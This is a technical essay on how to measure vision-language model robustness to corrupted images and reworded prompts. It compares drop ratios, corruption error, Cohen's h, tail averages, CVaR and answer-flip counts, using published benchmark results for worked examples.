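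Ackerman and colleagues add two objections. The measure is lopsided, since a fall from 80% to 10% gives 0.875 and a rise from 10% to 80% gives −7. It is also undefined when the clean score is zero and the damaged score is higher. That hardly matters for a whole dataset, but it is common when the ratio is computed for each question, because every question the model first got wrong has a clean score of zero. Leaving out the undefined cases removes exactly the questions on which the model improved.

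*CHAOS* (2025), a benchmark of questions about charts, combines the ratio of damaged to clean accuracy with a term for the errors on damaged charts. For the same drop in points, a model with lower clean accuracy gets a lower robustness score. This stops weak models from looking robust, but the combined score alone doesn't show whether a model lost a lot of accuracy or had little to begin with.

### Comparing errors with a reference model

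ImageNet-C's mean Corruption Error starts from errors instead of drops. For each corruption type *c*, it adds up the model's error rates *E* over the severity levels and divides by the same sum for a reference model:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_s E_{s,c}}{\sum_s E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean Corruption Error is the average over corruption types, written as a percentage. Hendrycks and Dietterich divided by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are harder than others for every classifier. As their reference, Saxena and colleagues use the checkpoint with the lowest clean accuracy, which is Gemma-3-12B on MMBench and Molmo2-8B on MMMU-Pro.

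For example, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rates for upsampling on MMBench are 14.2%, 24.7% and 37.9% at the three levels, which add up to 76.8. Gemma's are 17.2%, 29.9% and 46.8%, which add up to 93.9. Qwen's Corruption Error for upsampling is 76.8 divided by 93.9, or 82%. The same calculation gives 97% for Molmo2-8B.

Corruption Error compares models' error rates on damaged images, but it mostly reflects their error rates on clean ones. The error rate on damaged images is the clean error rate plus the drop, and most drops are tiny. If a corruption had no effect, the Corruption Error would be the model's clean error rate divided by the reference model's. For InternVL3.5-14B on MMMU-Pro, that ratio is 58.0 to 68.8, or 84.3%, and its mean Corruption Error is 85.0, the best of the nine checkpoints. Every other checkpoint's mean Corruption Error on MMMU-Pro is also within four points of its clean ratio.

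Saxena and colleagues recommend mean Corruption Error for ranking models by robustness. On MMMU-Pro, this ranking largely follows clean accuracy. It does add some information, since Gemma ranks sixth on clean accuracy but last on mean Corruption Error. The two measures also disagree in Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, where DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean photographs (25.6% against 23.9%) but has the better mean Corruption Error (73.4 against 76.7).

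To separate robustness from accuracy, Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a relative version that subtracts the clean error rate from every term:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_s \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_s \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

Relative corruption error is the model's total drop divided by AlexNet's total drop. ResNet-50 averages 105.0%, so it loses slightly more than AlexNet by this measure. Hendrycks and Dietterich saw so little progress in robustness because of scores like this one.

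The floor on accuracy complicates that conclusion. Averaged over the five levels of Gaussian noise, AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% to 11.4% and ResNet-50's from 76.1% to about 29%. ResNet-50 loses 47 points and AlexNet 45, which gives ResNet-50 a relative Corruption Error of 104. But AlexNet loses 80% of its correct answers, compared with 62% for ResNet-50. Because AlexNet's accuracy could not fall much further, ResNet-50 scores as slightly less robust even though it still recognises more than twice as many noisy photographs.

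The relative version also weights corruption types unequally. AlexNet loses 48.8 points to impulse noise and 17.2 to JPEG compression, so a point that another network loses to JPEG counts 2.8 times as much as a point lost to impulse noise. SqueezeNet, a small network, has a relative Corruption Error of 229 for JPEG. Including JPEG raises its average from about 110 over the other 14 types to 118 over all 15.

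### Dividing by visual gain

To allow for the answers that a model can get from the text alone, Saxena and colleagues divide the drop by the visual gain:

$$\text{relative corruption error}_s = \frac{\text{drop}_s}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_0} \times 100\%$$

This measure differs from the similarly named relative measure in ImageNet-C and uses no reference model. A value of 0% means the corruption had no effect on accuracy, and 100% means it lowered accuracy as much as removing the image. Qwen3-VL-8B's drop of 30.2 points under strong upsampling on MMBench is 63% of the 48.2 points it gains from the image.

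When a model's floor is high, the fairest correction is to divide its drop by the accuracy it gains from the images. The two Molmo2 models have nearly the same clean accuracy on MMMU-Pro and the same worst drop, 5.6 points. But Molmo2-4B gains 12.0 points from the images and Molmo2-8B only 7.4, so the drop is 47% of the gain for the smaller model and 76% for the larger.

The choice of denominator also affects which question set seems more sensitive to damaged images. Averaged over all settings and the nine checkpoints, accuracy falls by about 2.5 points on MMBench and 1.1 on MMMU-Pro. The loss is about 3% of clean accuracy on both. As a share of visual gain, it is roughly 5% on MMBench and 8% on MMMU-Pro, so MMMU-Pro looks more sensitive by that measure.

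Testers have to measure the floor rather than assume it equals chance. *VMMU* (2025), a set of Vietnamese exam questions, reports that commercial models averaged 51.5% with the visual evidence removed, though guessing would have produced only 25.9%. The models beat chance through elimination, subject knowledge, and some luck. With the visual evidence, they averaged 21.3 points higher, so a corruption that lowered accuracy by 10 points would destroy 47% of the visual gain. Using chance as the floor would put that figure at 21%.

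High floors are common. *MMGist* (2026) tested several well-known question sets with the images removed and found text-only accuracy of 51.2% on MMMU, the parent of MMMU-Pro, and 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams. Some questions can be answered from their wording or from general knowledge. The visual gain on such sets is small, so dividing by it magnifies any measurement error. Splitting the questions into categories makes this worse. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports visual gain, which it calls "image contribution", by category. Its visual maths category has only 20 questions, so a single answer changes accuracy by five percentage points.

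Saxena and colleagues' results hardly support their claim that the InternVL3.5 models do better on relative corruption error than on mean Corruption Error. On MMBench, the three models have mean relative corruption errors of 6.0%, 6.5% and 7.7%, all among the worst four.

### When the drop exceeds the visual gain

Qwen3-VL-4B's worst drop on MMMU-Pro is 7.4 points, which occurs under both strong upsampling and the strong elastic transform. Dividing this by the model's visual gain of 7.1 points gives a relative corruption error of 104%. Saxena and colleagues call the two settings "truly adversarial" because the model apparently does worse with these images than with no image.

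The finding looks much weaker when expressed as a number of questions. Of the 324 questions behind the percentages, the model got 102 right with clean images, 79 with no image and 78 under each of the two corruptions, so the whole claim depends on a difference of one question between no image and either corruption. If all 532 sampled questions had counted, the gap of 0.3 points would amount to one or two questions. Chance variation in a sample this small is far larger than that.

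Saxena and colleagues note that every visual gain in their results is above 7 points, so the division is well defined, but it is still unstable when the gain is only 23 questions. Qwen3-VL-4B's relative corruption error would be 120% with three more lucky guesses in the run without images and 92% with three fewer, in which case the corruption would no longer seem worse than having no image. On MMBench, where the same model gains about 411 questions from the images, three more or three fewer lucky guesses would change its worst relative corruption error of 55% by less than half a point.

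The model's mean of −6.8%, the best in the MMMU-Pro table, has the same weakness. It corresponds to an average improvement of half a point, or between one and two questions. All 133 drops are measured from a single clean score, so if Qwen3-VL-4B scored slightly low on the clean images by chance, all its drops are too small by the same amount. Saxena and colleagues take the negative mean to confirm that the model hardly relies on the images in MMMU-Pro. They are probably right, but the small visual gain already supports that conclusion, and the negative mean adds very little.

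A bad image can plausibly be worse than none. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) tested models on possessive words with different substitutes for the proper image. GPT-4o got 70.3% right with no image, 63.3% with an empty one and 26.6% with an unrelated one. Llama-4-Scout improved, from 39.1% with no image to 48.4% with an unrelated one. The floor therefore depends on how the tester removes the image, and for GPT-4o, using an empty image instead of none lowers it by seven points. A shift of even one point in Qwen3-VL-4B's floor, up or down, would be enough to settle whether upsampling is worse for it than no image.

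### Cohen's h

Ackerman and colleagues propose replacing the performance drop rate with Cohen's h, which statisticians use to describe the size of a difference between two proportions:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{A_s} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

Cohen's h runs from −π to π, and negative values mean a loss. Swapping the two accuracies changes only the sign, and the formula still works when clean accuracy is zero, so it avoids both problems with the older measure. The arcsine stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracy varies less by chance and a given difference is therefore easier to detect. A fall from 100% to 80% gives −0.93, but a fall from 80% to 60% gives only −0.44. To match the first fall, a model that starts at 80% would have to fall to about 36%.

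Ackerman and colleagues count the ready-made labels for Cohen's h as an advantage. Absolute values from 0.2 are "small", from 0.5 "medium" and from 0.8 "large". These labels are rules of thumb from the behavioural sciences, and they fit corruption benchmarks badly. The largest drop in VLM-RobustBench, Molmo2-8B's 33.9 points under strong upsampling, has an h of −0.79 and so counts as medium. On MMMU-Pro, even losing everything the image contributes would be a small effect at most for all nine checkpoints, because h does not account for the floor.

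A tester also has to choose what to apply h to. Ackerman and colleagues compute h separately for each question and its rewritten versions, divide by π so that it runs from −1 to 1, and then average over questions. VLM-RobustBench has only one damaged copy of each question per setting, so every question would score −1, 0 or 1. The average would then be the ordinary drop with a minus sign, and using h would have no advantage. If a model answers the original question correctly and there are ten rewritten versions, one failure gives a score of −0.20 and a second brings it to −0.30. The first failure counts about twice as much as the second, which suits a tester who cares whether a model is completely consistent.

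### Choosing a measure

Someone choosing a model for inputs with a known kind of damage doesn't need any of these ratios. They can compare the models' accuracy on inputs damaged that way, which on MMMU-Pro favours InternVL3.5-14B over the Molmo2 models, regardless of how much each model's accuracy drops. The absolute drop is most useful for checking whether an update has made a model more fragile, provided that clean accuracy has hardly changed.

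The relative drop helps when tasks are scored in different units, as in PromptRobust, but only if a model given a useless input would score near zero. That holds for object detection and for most questions with open answers. For multiple-choice questions about images, relative corruption error is better when the visual gain is large, as on MMBench. On MMMU-Pro, relative corruption error should at least be reported with the number of questions it is based on.

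Mean Corruption Error works for tracking a field's progress over years if the test and reference model stay the same and clean accuracy is reported beside it. Cohen's h is most useful for planning how many questions a test needs, because equal values of h are about equally easy to detect.

Readers can compute every measure here if a benchmark publishes the total number of questions and the number answered correctly with clean images, with damaged images and with no image. They can take a reference model's errors from the same table. On MMMU-Pro's 324 questions, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 102 correctly with clean images, 78 under strong upsampling and 79 with no image.

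## Measures of the worst settings

Each checkpoint in VLM-RobustBench has 133 drops on MMBench, and anyone choosing between checkpoints wants the worst drops summarized, preferably in one or two numbers. Saxena and colleagues report the largest drop and two counts of the drops that pass a threshold. Two more measures, the quantile and the tail average, come from finance, where banks use them to describe bad losses on investments. The five measures can rank the same checkpoints differently because some depend mainly on how often a model fails and others on how badly.

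### Five measures on the same drops

In these formulas, $d_s$ is a checkpoint's drop in setting *s*, *N* is the number of settings, and # counts the settings that meet a condition. The worst-case drop is the largest of the drops:

$$\text{worst-case drop} = \max_s d_s$$

The severe-failure rate and the share of catastrophic drops both count settings and differ only in the threshold:

$$\text{severe-failure rate} = \frac{\#\{s : d_s > 0.1\,A_{\text{clean}}\}}{N} \qquad \text{catastrophic share} = \frac{\#\{s : d_s > 10\}}{N}$$

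A quantile gives the drop that corresponds to a chosen share of the settings. The 95% quantile, for example, is the smallest number that at least 95% of the drops don't exceed. With 133 settings, that is the seventh-largest drop.

$$Q(p) = \min\left\{x : \frac{\#\{s : d_s \le x\}}{N} \ge p\right\}$$

The tail average is the mean of the *k* largest drops, where $d_{(1)}$ is the largest, $d_{(2)}$ the next largest, and so on:

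$$T_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d_{(i)}$$

With *k* = 1 the tail average is the worst-case drop, and with *k* = 133 it is the ordinary mean.

| MMBench | Qwen3-VL-4B | Molmo2-8B | InternVL3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case drop (points) | 26.3 | 33.9 | 30.5 |
| Average of the 3 largest drops | 21.7 | 26.1 | 24.5 |
| Average of the largest 5% | 14.5–15.0 | 16.7–17.0 | 18.3–19.6 |
| 95% quantile | 7.0–8.8 | 8.7–8.8 | 11.7–14.9 |
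| Catastrophic drops | 3 (2.3%) | 3 (2.3%) | 11 (8.3%) |
| Severe failures | 5 (3.8%) | 6 (4.5%) | 13 (9.8%) |
| Mean drop | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

Saxena and colleagues publish the worst-case drop and the two rates. The other rows are calculated from their tables. Some entries are ranges because the tables list only each checkpoint's five worst corruptions at every severity level, and give the on/off transforms as averages over the nine checkpoints.

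### How often and how badly

Qwen3-VL-4B and Molmo2-8B have the same number of catastrophic drops, but Molmo2-8B's average 26.1 points and Qwen3-VL-4B's average 21.7. InternVL3.5-4B has 11 catastrophic drops, nearly four times as many as Molmo2-8B, but its worst drop is smaller than Molmo2-8B's. Neither the count nor the maximum alone measures both how often a model fails and how badly.

The quantile has the same blind spot as the counts. Molmo2-8B's 95% quantile is about 8.8 points, and it would still be 8.8 if strong upsampling cost the model 60 points instead of 33.9, because six drops can be any size at all without moving the seventh. In finance the quantile of a loss is its value at risk, or VaR, and the tail average is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, describe CVaR as the more consistent measure of the two.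 They also found a way to calculate both at once. For the largest share *q* of the drops, their formula amounts to

$$\text{CVaR}_q = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{qN}\sum_s \max(d_s - \eta,\,0)\right\}$$

One picks a threshold *η*, adds up how far the drops exceed it, divides by the number of settings in the tail (*qN*), and adds the threshold back. The tail average is the minimum of this result over all thresholds. For a tail made up of Molmo2-8B's three largest drops (33.9, 25.6 and 18.9 points), *qN* is 3. With a threshold of 10 points, the excesses are 23.9, 15.6 and 8.9, which sum to 48.4. Dividing by 3 gives 16.1, and adding 10 gives 26.1, the average in the table. A threshold of 20 gives 26.5, which is too high. Any threshold between the third- and fourth-largest drops gives the minimum, so finding the tail average this way also finds the quantile.

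A benchmark has so few settings that the exact definition of the tail average matters. Five per cent of 133 settings is 6.65. For Molmo2-8B, the six largest drops average 17.6 to 17.8 points and the seven largest 16.3 to 16.5. Counting six settings in full and the seventh at 65% of its weight gives the 16.7 to 17.0 in the table. In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) warn that most definitions of the tail average, also called expected shortfall, agree when losses vary continuously but can differ when losses come in jumps, as they do with a finite list of settings. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* derives the measure's properties for such cases, including losses from a finite set of scenarios. The simplest solution is to report the average over a whole number of settings, such as the worst three or the worst seven.

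Acerbi and Tasche also note that VaR is not in general a "coherent" measure of risk, which requires, among other things, that combining two portfolios never creates more risk than the two had separately. Quantiles can break this rule in a benchmark too. Suppose a model loses 30 points on chart questions in 4 of 100 settings, loses 30 points on photo questions in 4 other settings, and loses nothing elsewhere. The 95% quantile is zero for charts and zero for photos. In a combined test with equal numbers of both, the model loses 15 points in 8 settings, so the 95% quantile is 15. Someone who read only the separate reports would have no warning of this loss. The average of the five worst drops follows the rule in this example, since it is 24 points for each kind of question and 15 for the combined test.

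The tester must still choose how many of the largest drops to include in the tail average, and that choice can change how models rank. Molmo2-8B is worse than InternVL3.5-4B on the single largest drop and on the average of the largest three. The two are about level when the average covers four settings, and InternVL3.5-4B is worse when it covers anywhere from five settings to the largest 5%. A short tail mostly reflects how large the worst drops are, while a longer one gives more weight to the number of bad settings. Testers can report two tail lengths without running more tests, since they have already measured the drops.

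### What a threshold decides

The relative and fixed thresholds are nearly the same on MMBench, because clean accuracy is between 85% and 91% and a tenth of that is about 9 points. They are far apart on MMMU-Pro.

| MMMU-Pro | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 33.0 | 40.7 |
| Relative threshold (points) | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Severe failures | 36 (27.1%) | 17 (12.8%) |
| Catastrophic drops | 0 | 5 (3.8%) |

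Gemma has the highest severe-failure rate of the nine checkpoints but no catastrophic drops, because it loses a moderate amount in many settings. Qwen3-VL-30B has fewer than half as many severe failures as Gemma but the most catastrophic drops. It loses 12 to 14 points in five settings, all involving upsampling, zoom blur or the elastic transform.

Gemma's lack of catastrophic drops also depends on a single question. On a test of 324 questions, a drop of more than 10 points means at least 33 lost answers, and Gemma loses 32 under strong upsampling and 32 under strong zoom blur. Its severe failure rate is just as sensitive to the relative threshold. Gemma has a severe failure when it loses at least 11 answers, and it loses exactly 10 in seven more settings, so lowering the cut from 3.3 points to 3.0 would raise its rate from 27.1% to 32.3%. Similarly, on MMBench, Molmo2-4B loses 85 of 853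 answers under strong zoom blur, and losing 86 would have given it a fourth catastrophic drop.

The choice of threshold even determines which question set looks more dangerous. Over all nine checkpoints, 4.8% of the drops on MMBench are catastrophic, compared with 0.8% of those on MMMU-Pro. But the severe-failure rate averages 6% on MMBench and 11% on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues write that MMBench has the higher severe-failure rates, though in their own results this is true only for Molmo2-4B.

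The fixed threshold is better for measuring how many extra mistakes a user will see. But it is close to useless on MMMU-Pro, where Qwen3-VL-4B and Molmo2-8B gain less than 8 points from the images, so a count of zero severe failures was almost guaranteed. The relative threshold avoids this problem, but it counts smaller point losses as severe for weaker models. A loss of 3.5 points is a severe failure for Gemma and an ordinary one for Qwen3-VL-30B.

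Publishing a benchmark's counts of drops at several thresholds can avoid most of this. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-4B and Molmo2-8B tie at the 10-point threshold, but Molmo2-8B has three settings to Qwen's two at 15 points, and one to Qwen's none at 30 points. The full sorted list of 133 drops would be even better and would fit on half a page.

### The maximum depends on the list

A worst case is the worst of whatever the testers tried. Removing a few settings from VLM-RobustBench changes the comparison between Qwen3-VL-4B and Molmo2-8B completely:

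| Settings included (MMBench) | Qwen3-VL-4B, worst drop | Molmo2-8B, worst drop |
|---|---|---|
| All 133 | 26.3 | 33.9 |
| Without strong upsampling | 25.8 | 25.6 |
| Without strong upsampling or the strong elastic transform | 13.1 | 18.9 |
| Without any upsampling or elastic transform | 9.6–10.0 | 9.4–10.0 |

Qwen's clear lead becomes a tie when one setting is left out, returns when a second is left out, and disappears again when a total of six are left out. Leaving out those six also removes every catastrophic drop for both models. A benchmark of 15 corruption types (as many as ImageNet-C has) drawn at random from the 49 in VLM-RobustBench would have a 48% chance of missing both upsampling and the elastic transform, in which case it would show no drop of more than 10 points for either model.

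Adding a setting can only raise the worst-case drop or leave it unchanged. Each measured drop also includes some chance error, which tends to inflate the largest one. A worst-case drop of 20 points over 20 settings is therefore not comparable to one of 25 points over 200, and comparing two models' worst cases requires testing both on the same settings.

The clearest measurement of this effect comes from studies of prompt wording. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) took a small set of varied user requests and had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each. People then checked and corrected the paraphrases so that every version was fluent and had the same meaning. GPT-4 Turbo compared each of the tested model's answers with one of its own. The score is the estimated percentage of these comparisons that the tested model wins.

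For Llama-2-70B-chat, Cao and colleagues calculated the worst and best scores for every possible combination of one to eleven wordings, and averaged them by the number of wordings:

| Wordings tried per request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst score | 29.18 | 21.01 | 17.48 | 13.95 | 11.19 | 9.38 |
| Best score | 29.18 | 37.34 | 41.97 | 47.55 | 52.18 | 54.86 |

The model and its answers are the same in every column. With one wording the model looks mediocre, and with eleven its worst score is less than a third as high. The second wording alone accounts for about 40% of the fall. The eleventh still lowered the score by 0.55 points, almost as much as the tenth (0.60), although Cao and colleagues considered ten paraphrases sufficient because the curve flattens. Eleven wordings drawn at random from all the ways of putting a request have only a 43% chance ($1 - 0.95^{11}$)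 of including at least one from the worst 5%.

Cao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and six open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Developers have long since replaced all of these models, and current ones may respond quite differently to rewording. For any model, however, adding more wordings to the test cannot raise the minimum score.

Cao and colleagues also tried to predict which wording would be worst, with little success. The worst wordings for one model were rarely the worst for another, and even the three Llama models had only 2% of their worst wordings in common. A model's familiarity with the text of a prompt didn't help much to predict the worst wording either. When Llama-2-70B-chat was shown its best and worst prompts and had to choose which would help it answer better, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The worst wording therefore has to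 be found by trying many, which makes it all the more important to report how many were tried.

### Worst for each question, or worst overall

The 9.38 is easy to misread. Cao and colleagues found the worst wording separately for each request and then averaged the scores, so no single way of phrasing things gives 9.38. A user would have to hit on the worst wording every time. VLM-RobustBench works in the opposite order, averaging over the questions in each setting and then picking the worst setting. With $Y_{ij}$ for the score on question *j* under condition *i*, and *J* questions, the two procedures are related by

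$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\min_i Y_{ij} \;\le\; \min_i \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j} Y_{ij}$$

The worst wording's accuracy can be much higher than the average of each question's worst case. If a test has two questions and two wordings, and each wording fails on a different question, both wordings score 50%, so the worst wording's accuracy is 50%. The average of each question's worst case is zero, because each question fails under one of the wordings.

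Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, put the same instruction template around every question, as a software product would, and studied how the total score varied between templates. They ran 15 open models with 100 templates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Within a single subject, most models' best and worst templates were about 10 points apart on average. Much of this variation cancelled out when scores were averaged over all the subjects. The differences between templates were then fairly small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template.

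Maia Polo and colleagues propose reporting the whole distribution of scores over templates and reading quantiles from it, instead of reporting a worst score. They take the median as typical performance and the 95% quantile as what an expert at writing prompts could achieve. For products used by the general public, they use the 5% quantile to describe the low end for someone who knows nothing about writing prompts. Trying more templates makes the estimate of a quantile more precise without systematically lowering it, whereas it tends to lower the minimum.

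Running 100 templates in full would cost 100 times as much as an ordinary test. Their method, PromptEval, runs only a small share of the combinations and estimates the others. It borrows a formula from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different questions:

$$P(\text{template } i \text{ gets question } j \text{ right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

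Here $\theta_i$ describes how well the template works and $\beta_j$ how hard the question is. PromptEval picks combinations so that every template and every question gets about the same number of trials, then fits $\theta_i$ and $\beta_j$ to the results. Some versions also estimate $\theta_i$ from features of the template, such as its colons and line breaks. The method then predicts the results for untested combinations, averages the results for each template, and sorts the averages. On MMLU, it accurately estimated the quantiles over 100 templates with about as much computation as two ordinary runs.

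The method works best near the middle of the distribution. About 200 answers were enough to estimate the median well, but the extreme quantiles, which matter for worst cases, usually needed more. The formula also assumes that a bad template lowers accuracy on every question to a similar degree, so a template that does much worse on geography questions but better on algebra would be rated average. The method isn't specific to wording, so a tester could also try it on corruptions, using a partial run to find the likely worst settings and then testing those on every question.

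### Ranking models by risk

With several tail lengths to choose from, one can ask whether a model is better at all of them. Economists compare investments in this way. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, brought the method to language models. They give each of a model's answers a score, with higher scores being better, and compare the distributions of scores of two models X and Y. If $F^{(-1)}(p)$ is the *p*-quantile of the scores, then X has first-order dominance over Y when

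$$F_X^{(-1)}(p) \ge F_Y^{(-1)}(p) \quad \text{for every } p$$

and second-order dominance when

$$\int_0^p F_X^{(-1)}(t)\,dt \;\ge\; \int_0^p F_Y^{(-1)}(t)\,dt \quad \text{for every } p$$

Dividing the integral by *p* gives the average of the worst share *p* of the scores. One model therefore has second-order dominance over another when this average is better for every *p*, including *p* = 1, where it is the mean of all the scores. Anyone who prefers higher scores and dislikes risk, however strongly, will prefer the dominant model.

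The same comparison works for drops over settings, with smaller drops being better. Qwen3-VL-4B doesn't have first-order dominance over Molmo2-8B on MMBench, because its largest drop is smaller but its second-largest is bigger by two questions (25.8 points against 25.6). Its tail average is still smaller for every length from one setting to seven, and so is its mean over all settings. The published figures don't cover tail lengths between seven settings and the full set, but second-order dominance looks likely. Neither Molmo2-8B nor InternVL3.5-4B dominates the other at either order, since InternVL3.5-4B has the smaller worst drop and Molmo2-8B the smaller mean. Choosing between those two requires judging how much a few very large drops matter.

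Such crossings are common, so Nitsure and colleagues measure how badly each pair of models violates dominance. They add up the squared gap between the two curves and calculate what share of the total comes from places where the supposed winner is behind. The share runs from 0, when the supposed winner fully dominates, to 1, when the other model does. They rank the models by their average share against all rivals and test statistically whether the differences could be due to chance.

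They tested this on about 5,000 instructions, scoring the answers with a combination of eight automatic measures. Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate, a common measure of how often a model beats the others, but close to last in the risk-based rankings because its bad answers were so bad. The result shows that a model's rank can change a lot when the severity of its failures counts. It isn't evidence about corrupted inputs, because the tail covers answers to different, uncorrupted instructions.

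Nitsure and colleagues also reject a popular shortcut, the mean score minus the standard deviation, because it can contradict dominance. Suppose one model's accuracy is the same in all 133 settings, and another's is identical except for one setting where it does 10 points better. The second model's mean is 0.08 points higher, but its standard deviation is 0.86 points instead of 0, so the formula ranks it lower even though it is never worse.

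### Pessimism about settings nobody meets

The main objection to worst-case measures is that they give all the weight to one setting, however rare it is. A company whose product never enlarges images might choose Qwen3-VL-4B over Molmo2-8B for its smaller loss under strong upsampling, a difference that would never affect the company's customers.

Attempts to improve the worst case can also lower average performance. Cao and colleagues tried a voting method, in which the model combines its predictions for all eleven wordings into a single answer. Every wording then gets the same answer, so the worst score equals the average. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the worst score rose from 9.38 to 31.36 and the average rose from 29.18 to 31.36. For Llama-2-13B-chat, the worst score rose from 4.83 to 17.26, but the average fell from 23.97 to 17.26. Both models needed several times as much computation.

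The usual reply is to let the use decide the list. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, make this case for wordings, after testing 20 models on 39 tasks with thousands of paraphrased instructions. They recommend a model's best score over all wordings for a developer who will build one fixed instruction into a product, and its average score for those who publish general-purpose models. For an application with many functions and prompts that users can see, they combine the two:

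$$\text{combined score} = \text{best} \times \big(1 - (\text{best} - \text{average})\big)$$

On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7B scored 0.74 with its best instruction but only 0.17 on average across instructions, for a combined score of 0.32. A developer who tests many instructions and keeps the best one can expect a score slightly below 0.74, because the top result is partly luck, and has no reason to care about the worst instruction. People who write their own instructions will get scores much nearer 0.17.

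The same reasoning applies to corruptions. A company that never enlarges pictures can remove upsampling from the list and take the maximum over the rest. This answers the objection well, as long as the company fixes its list before seeing the results. Removing one or two settings afterwards can produce almost any verdict, as the comparison of Qwen3-VL-4B and Molmo2-8B shows.

Many testers don't know how their users' images will arrive, and for them the tail average offers a middle course. It equals the largest expected drop over every possible mix of settings in which no single setting has more than a given share *c* of the images:

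$$T_k = \max_w \sum_s w_s\, d_s \quad \text{where } 0 \le w_s \le c = \frac{1}{k} \text{ and } \sum_s w_s = 1$$

In the worst mix, the worst setting gets as many images as the limit allows, then the next worst, until every image is assigned. The expected drop equals the benchmark mean if all settings must have equal shares, and the worst-case drop if one setting may have every image. The average over the largest 5% of drops is between the two and corresponds to a limit of 15% for any one setting. If no setting exceeds 15% of users' images, the expected drop on images like MMBench's can't exceed 17.0 points for Molmo2-8B or 15.0 for Qwen3-VL-4B, well below their worst-case drops of 33.9 and 26.3. These bounds don't hold for a product that puts every image through the same resizing step, because one setting then has a 100% share.

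## Failures of single questions that cancel out in the total

High-severity JPEG compression lowers the Qwen3-VL family's MMBench score by only 0.31 points. Yet about 1.4% of the questions go from right to wrong. The score barely moves because another 1.1% or so go from wrong to right. Every drop is the difference between two such numbers:

$$\text{drop} = \text{harmful flips} - \text{helpful flips}$$

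A harmful flip is a question that a model answers correctly with the clean input and wrongly with the damaged one. A helpful flip is the reverse. The rate of each is its share of all questions.

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly with clean images, and then a corruption causes 60 flips in each direction:

| | Right when damaged | Wrong when damaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
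| Right when clean | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Wrong when clean | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The model scores 80% with and without the corruption, so its drop is zero, even though 120 answers changed between right and wrong. A corruption that changed no answers would also give a drop of zero.

There is a limit to how much a drop can hide. Helpful flips can come only from questions that the model got wrong with clean inputs, so

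$$\text{harmful flips} \le \text{drop} + (1 - A_{\text{clean}})$$

In the example, a drop of zero could hide at most 200 harmful flips. A model with 95% clean accuracy could hide only 50.

Cancelled flips don't always matter. A photo-tagging service with millions of unrelated customers makes as many mistakes as before, so its customers as a group are no worse off. But a clinic that has checked that a model reads its forms correctly may find that its own questions are among the 60 that the model now gets wrong, and corrected answers to other questions won't help it.

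Nor is every harmful flip a sign of damage. When a model is almost undecided between two options, any small change to the image can tip it. If it has a chance *p* of answering a question correctly, independently for the clean and the damaged image, then it goes from right to wrong with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and from wrong to right with the same probability. Random reshuffling of this kind produces equal numbers of harmful and helpful flips and, on average, no drop. The number of helpful flips is therefore a rough guide to how many of the harmful ones might be reshuffling. (The two numbers together also determine how precisely a test can measure the drop.)

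### Flips in VLM-RobustBench

Saxena and colleagues report both kinds of flip, averaged over their nine checkpoints:

| Severity level | Harmful flips (%) | Helpful flips (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, low | 1.79 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| MMBench, mid | 3.37 | 1.49 | 1.88 |
| MMBench, high | 6.33 | 1.78 | 4.55 |
| MMMU-Pro, low | 2.16 | 1.74 | 0.42 |
| MMMU-Pro, mid | 3.20 | 2.31 | 0.89 |
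| MMMU-Pro, high | 4.47 | 2.82 | 1.65 |

They take the small number of helpful flips on MMBench as confirmation that the drops are real failures, not noise. That is convincing at high severity, where harmful flips outnumber helpful ones by 3.6 to 1. At low severity the ratio is only 1.7 to 1, and reshuffling could account for more than half of the harmful flips.

Harmful flips outnumber helpful ones by less on MMMU-Pro than on MMBench, which Saxena and colleagues attribute to the models' lower reliance on MMMU-Pro's images. Differences in clean accuracy also explain part of the gap. The nine checkpoints average 88% on clean MMBench questions, so only 12 questions in a hundred can flip from wrong to right, compared with 64 on MMMU-Pro. At high severity, the models correct about 15% of their wrong answers on MMBench and only 4% on MMMU-Pro. They lose 7% of their right answers on MMBench and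 12% on MMMU-Pro, even though accuracy drops nearly three times as much on MMBench.

The denominator also matters for single models. Qwen3-VL-8B has harmful flips on 32.4% of MMBench questions under high upsampling and on 1.4% under strong JPEG compression. Elsewhere, Saxena and colleagues report 36.3% and 1.6% for the same model and corruptions, with the same definition. The second pair are apparently percentages of the questions that the model answered correctly with clean images. Its clean accuracy is 90.2%, and 36.3% of that is 32.7%, which is close to 32.4% but not exactly equal.

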